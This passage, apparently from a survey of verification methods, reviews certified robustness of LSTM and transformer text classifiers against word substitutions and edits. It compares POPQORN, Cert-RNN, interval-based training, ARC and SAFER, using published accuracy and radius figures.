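Ko and colleagues used POPQORN to look for the words that matter most to a classifier. They trained LSTMs to sort questions by the type of answer they ask for, computed a separate $l_2$ radius for each word, and called the three words with the smallest radii the most sensitive. These included "name" in a question that asks for an entity and "mountain" in a question about a location.

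Ko and colleagues see this as consistent with human judgement. The evidence is weak, since three words picked at random from a ten-word question would include a particular word 30% of the time. The paper doesn't compare the radii with a simpler way of ranking words.

Du and colleagues did the same with Cert-RNN and an LSTM that detects toxic comments. They found no significant words in the harmless comments. For five toxic comments, they give a radius for every word, so we can check whether a word's position matters. The last column of the table gives the rank correlation between position and radius, which would be 1 if every word had a larger radius than the one before it.

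| Start of the comment | Words and punctuation marks | Smallest radius | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "this is a stupid idea" | 17 | "stupid" | 0.96 |
| "you are an idiot" | 13 | "idiot" | 0.87 |
| "hi , idiot" | 14 | "idiot" | 0.91 |
| "oh yeah , you 're" | 14 | "hypocrisy" | 0.59 |
| "you must be a" | 14 | "loser" and "mental" | 0.75 |

The radii rise strongly with position in all five comments. Repeated words help separate the effect of position from that of meaning, because they have the same vector each time. In the first comment, "is" has radii of 0.0188, 0.0320 and 0.0334 at positions 2, 8 and 10. The repeated "of" and "to" in other comments also have larger radii the second time, while a repeated comma has a smaller radius.

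But the insults also stand out from their neighbours. In the second comment, "idiot" has a radius of 0.0149, against 0.0188 for the words on either side. Comparing each word with its neighbours therefore seems more informative than ranking all the words in a comment. In the first comment, "this" ranks among the three most sensitive words, while "junk" has a radius almost twice as large, probably because it comes later.

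As with the image slices, the cause could be the network itself or slack from the verifier. Deleting each word in turn and rerunning the network would measure that word's influence without the slack.

### Adversarial and verified training

Du and colleagues also used certified radii to compare training methods. They tested two versions of adversarial training, one with a single gradient step per attack (FGSM) and one with several smaller steps (PGD). They also tested verified training, which works like RNN-Guard's training but bounds the worst-case loss with intervals.

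They conclude that adversarial training makes the networks only slightly more provably robust. For toxic comments, the paper's text gives a radius of 0.0205 without a defence, 0.0258 with FGSM, 0.0238 with PGD and 0.0416 with interval-based training. But two of its tables give 0.0332 for the undefended network. If the tables are right, adversarial training reduced the radius by 22% to 28%, and interval-based training increased it by a quarter instead of doubling it. Random variation between samples of 500 comments is far too small to explain the discrepancy.

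They then replaced the intervals in verified training with bounds from Cert-RNN. The table gives the radii of the vanilla networks, with their accuracies in brackets.

| Task | Ordinary training | Verified, intervals | Verified, Cert-RNN bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 0.0207 (76%) | 0.0219 (80%) | 0.0224 (79%) |
| Toxic comments | 0.0332 (90%) | 0.0428 (91%) | 0.0436 (90%) |
| Web addresses | 0.0361 (94%) | 0.0702 (92%) | 0.0730 (91%) |

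Cert-RNN's bounds increase the radii by only 2% to 4% over intervals, and accuracy is one percentage point lower on each task. Cert-RNN also measures the radii, which may account for the small gain.

### Training against word substitutions

Another line of work starts from lists of substitute words. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) let an attacker replace every word in a text with one of up to eight similar words. They took the candidates from a vector space that keeps antonyms apart and used a language model to remove those that would make the text implausible. Under these rules, the median movie review in the IMDB dataset has $10^{31}$ variants.

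Their verifier puts the smallest possible box around the vectors of each word's substitutes and propagates intervals through the network. For a gate product, it multiplies the endpoints of the two intervals and keeps the smallest and largest of the four products. These bounds are much looser than those from back-substitution on an ordinary network, so they trained the networks to have tight intervals by minimising a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and the worst-case bound.

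The table gives results on 1,000 IMDB reviews. The true robust accuracy lies between the accuracy under attack and the certified accuracy.

| Training | LSTM, under attack | LSTM, certified | Convolutional network, under attack | Convolutional network, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.9% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Random substitutions added | 33.0% | 0.0% | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Interval-based | 64.7% | 63.0% | 75.0% | 74.2% |

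Jia and colleagues suggest that accumulated slack may explain the LSTM's lower figures. After training, however, slack can account for at most 1.7 percentage points of the LSTM's missing certificates. Slack may still have hurt training by ruling out networks that are robust but have wide intervals. The convolutional network's accuracy on unchanged reviews was 81%, compared with 89% after ordinary training.

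If a word's substitutes lie along a diagonal, most of the box around them is empty. Jia and colleagues therefore added a trained layer that transforms the word vectors before the verifier computes the box. Without this layer, the convolutional network's certified accuracy on development data never exceeded 52.2%.

Giving all similar words the same vector would be a simpler defence, since substitutions would then change nothing, but it would also give "good" and "bad" the same vector. Chains of similar words link 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary, including those two, into one group.

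*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) starts from a tighter set, the simplex of all weighted averages of the substitutes' vectors. A linear function has the same maximum over this simplex as over the vectors themselves, so bounding the first weighted sum loses no precision.

### Certifying edited strings

Deleting or duplicating a word shifts all the later words, so a box around each position no longer covers the change. *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) solves this with a method called ARC. The user writes rules, such as "delete a stop word" or "replace a word with a synonym", and sets how many times each rule may apply.

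Take the phrase "to the movie", where one of the first two words may disappear and "movie" may become "film" or "movies". There are nine variants, and running an LSTM on each takes 21 cell evaluations in total. ARC reduces this number in two ways:

1. **Shared beginnings.** Variants that start with the same words have the same state up to that point, so the program computes it once. This leaves 12 evaluations.
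2. **Merged states.** ARC puts an interval around all states that have used up the same original words and the same number of edits. After "to the" with one deletion, for example, the remaining text is either "to" or "the", and one interval covers both states. It also covers "film" and "movies" with one interval. Now seven evaluations are enough.

If the only rule is substitution, the intervals $H_{j,k}$ after $j$ words and exactly $k$ changes follow from

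$$H_{j,k} = \text{LSTM}(x_j, H_{j-1,k}) \;\sqcup\; \text{LSTM}(\text{box}(S_j), H_{j-1,k-1}),$$

where $\sqcup$ means the smallest interval that contains both, and $S_j$ now contains only the substitutes. For 22 words and up to three changes, this takes at most 154 evaluations, and the number grows only linearly with the length of the text. According to Zhang and colleagues, an earlier method by Xu and others (2020), who developed auto_LiRPA, also shares and merges states but handles only substitutions.

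Merging loses precision. The intervals $[1, 2]$ and $[10, 12]$ become $[1, 12]$, which includes many values that no variant produces. ARC therefore also depends on training the network against its own bounds.

Zhang and colleagues tested LSTMs on sentences from movie reviews, allowing up to two stop-word deletions and two synonym substitutions. Each sentence has few enough edited versions to check them all, so they could also measure the true robust accuracy. In the table, "HotFlip" means adversarial training with an attack that uses gradients to choose its edits.

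| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Certified | Truly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.6% | 4.6% | 68.9% |
| Random edits added | 84.0% | 5.5% | 74.4% |
| HotFlip | 84.0% | 4.3% | 74.6% |
| ARC | 82.5% | 72.5% | 77.0% |

ARC training raises certified accuracy by 68 percentage points but true robust accuracy by only 8. Adversarial training with HotFlip raises true robust accuracy by almost 6 points and slightly lowers certified accuracy. This undercuts the conclusions that Du and colleagues drew about adversarial training from certified radii. In another test, with two substitutions in IMDB reviews, a network trained with ASCC was truly robust on 80.8% of reviews and an ARC-trained network on 78.2%. ARC could certify 71.0% of reviews for the ARC-trained network and none for the ASCC-trained one.

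The gap between certified and true accuracy grows with the number of edits. For a network trained on up to two duplications and two synonyms, the gap was 3.6 points with one edit of each kind, 8.6 with two and 12.4 with three. ARC still certified 41.7% of the test set with five of each, where the largest set had about $10^{10}$ variants.

Zhang and colleagues also compared ARC with POPQORN on 100 sentences with up to three synonyms. For POPQORN, they used a ball large enough to include the farthest synonym.

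| Network | ARC certified | POPQORN certified | POPQORN crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 5% | 28% | 1% |
| ARC training | 67% | 22% | 45% |

On the ordinary network, POPQORN certified more than five times as many sentences as ARC, even though its ball covers many vectors that aren't words. Linear bounds are clearly better than intervals when the network hasn't been trained for either. On the ARC-trained network, POPQORN's crashes obscure the comparison, but it certified only 40% of the sentences on which it ran. It took 12.7 minutes per sentence, compared with 0.17 seconds for ARC. Back-substitution with the word lists, as derived above, might combine the better bounds with the right set of inputs.

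### What each certificate promises

SAFER, another method in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, applies randomised smoothing to word substitutions. On an LSTM trained with ARC, SAFER certified 86.7% of IMDB reviews against two substitutions, while ARC certified 79.6%. The percentages aren't directly comparable because SAFER's guarantee is statistical and applies to the smoothed classifier.

| Method | Changes covered | Words that may change | Type of guarantee |
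|---|---|---|---|
| POPQORN | Any vector within a radius | One in the text experiment, all in principle | Proof |
| Cert-RNN | Any vector within a radius | One in the text experiments | Proof |
| Jia and colleagues | Listed substitutes | All | Proof |
| ARC | Listed substitutions, deletions and duplications | Up to a chosen number | Proof |
| SAFER | Listed substitutes | Two in the comparison above | Statistical |

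A certificate over a list of word changes is easy to explain because it guarantees that no combination of those changes alters the classifier's output. It does not cover synonyms missing from the list, and a bad list may include changes that alter the text's meaning. To get a similar guarantee from a certified radius, a user would have to check which words lie within it.

Ball certificates can cover rounding errors in the embeddings, which word lists can't. Storing embeddings with fewer digits moves every vector slightly, and a certificate for all frames at once can prove that the answer stays the same. This could matter when someone compresses a model for a small device, but rounding isn't an attack on the text.

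A limit on the number of edited characters is more natural for attacks that use typing errors. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) limits the Levenshtein distance, which counts the character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one string into another.

### Transformers

Research on text certification also covers transformers, which process all words in parallel. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) discusses them alongside POPQORN and ARC, and notes that transformers also multiply varying signals together.

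*Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that interval-based training gave no usable certificate for the transformer BERT. The paper attributes this to the network's depth, since interval bounds grow exponentially from layer to layer. Depth can't be the whole explanation, because the LSTM that Jia and colleagues trained applies its cell hundreds of times on a long review and still reached 63%. The LSTM's small size and training from scratch may have helped. The 2022 paper's own method certified 76.45% of IMDB reviews and 90.58% of Yelp reviews.

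*STR-Cert* compares a vision transformer with two text-recognition designs that use LSTM decoders. As the perturbation grows, the share of inputs certified falls faster for the LSTM designs. *STR-Cert* attributes this to the transformer predicting all characters in parallel, so a longer word adds no depth to the analysis.
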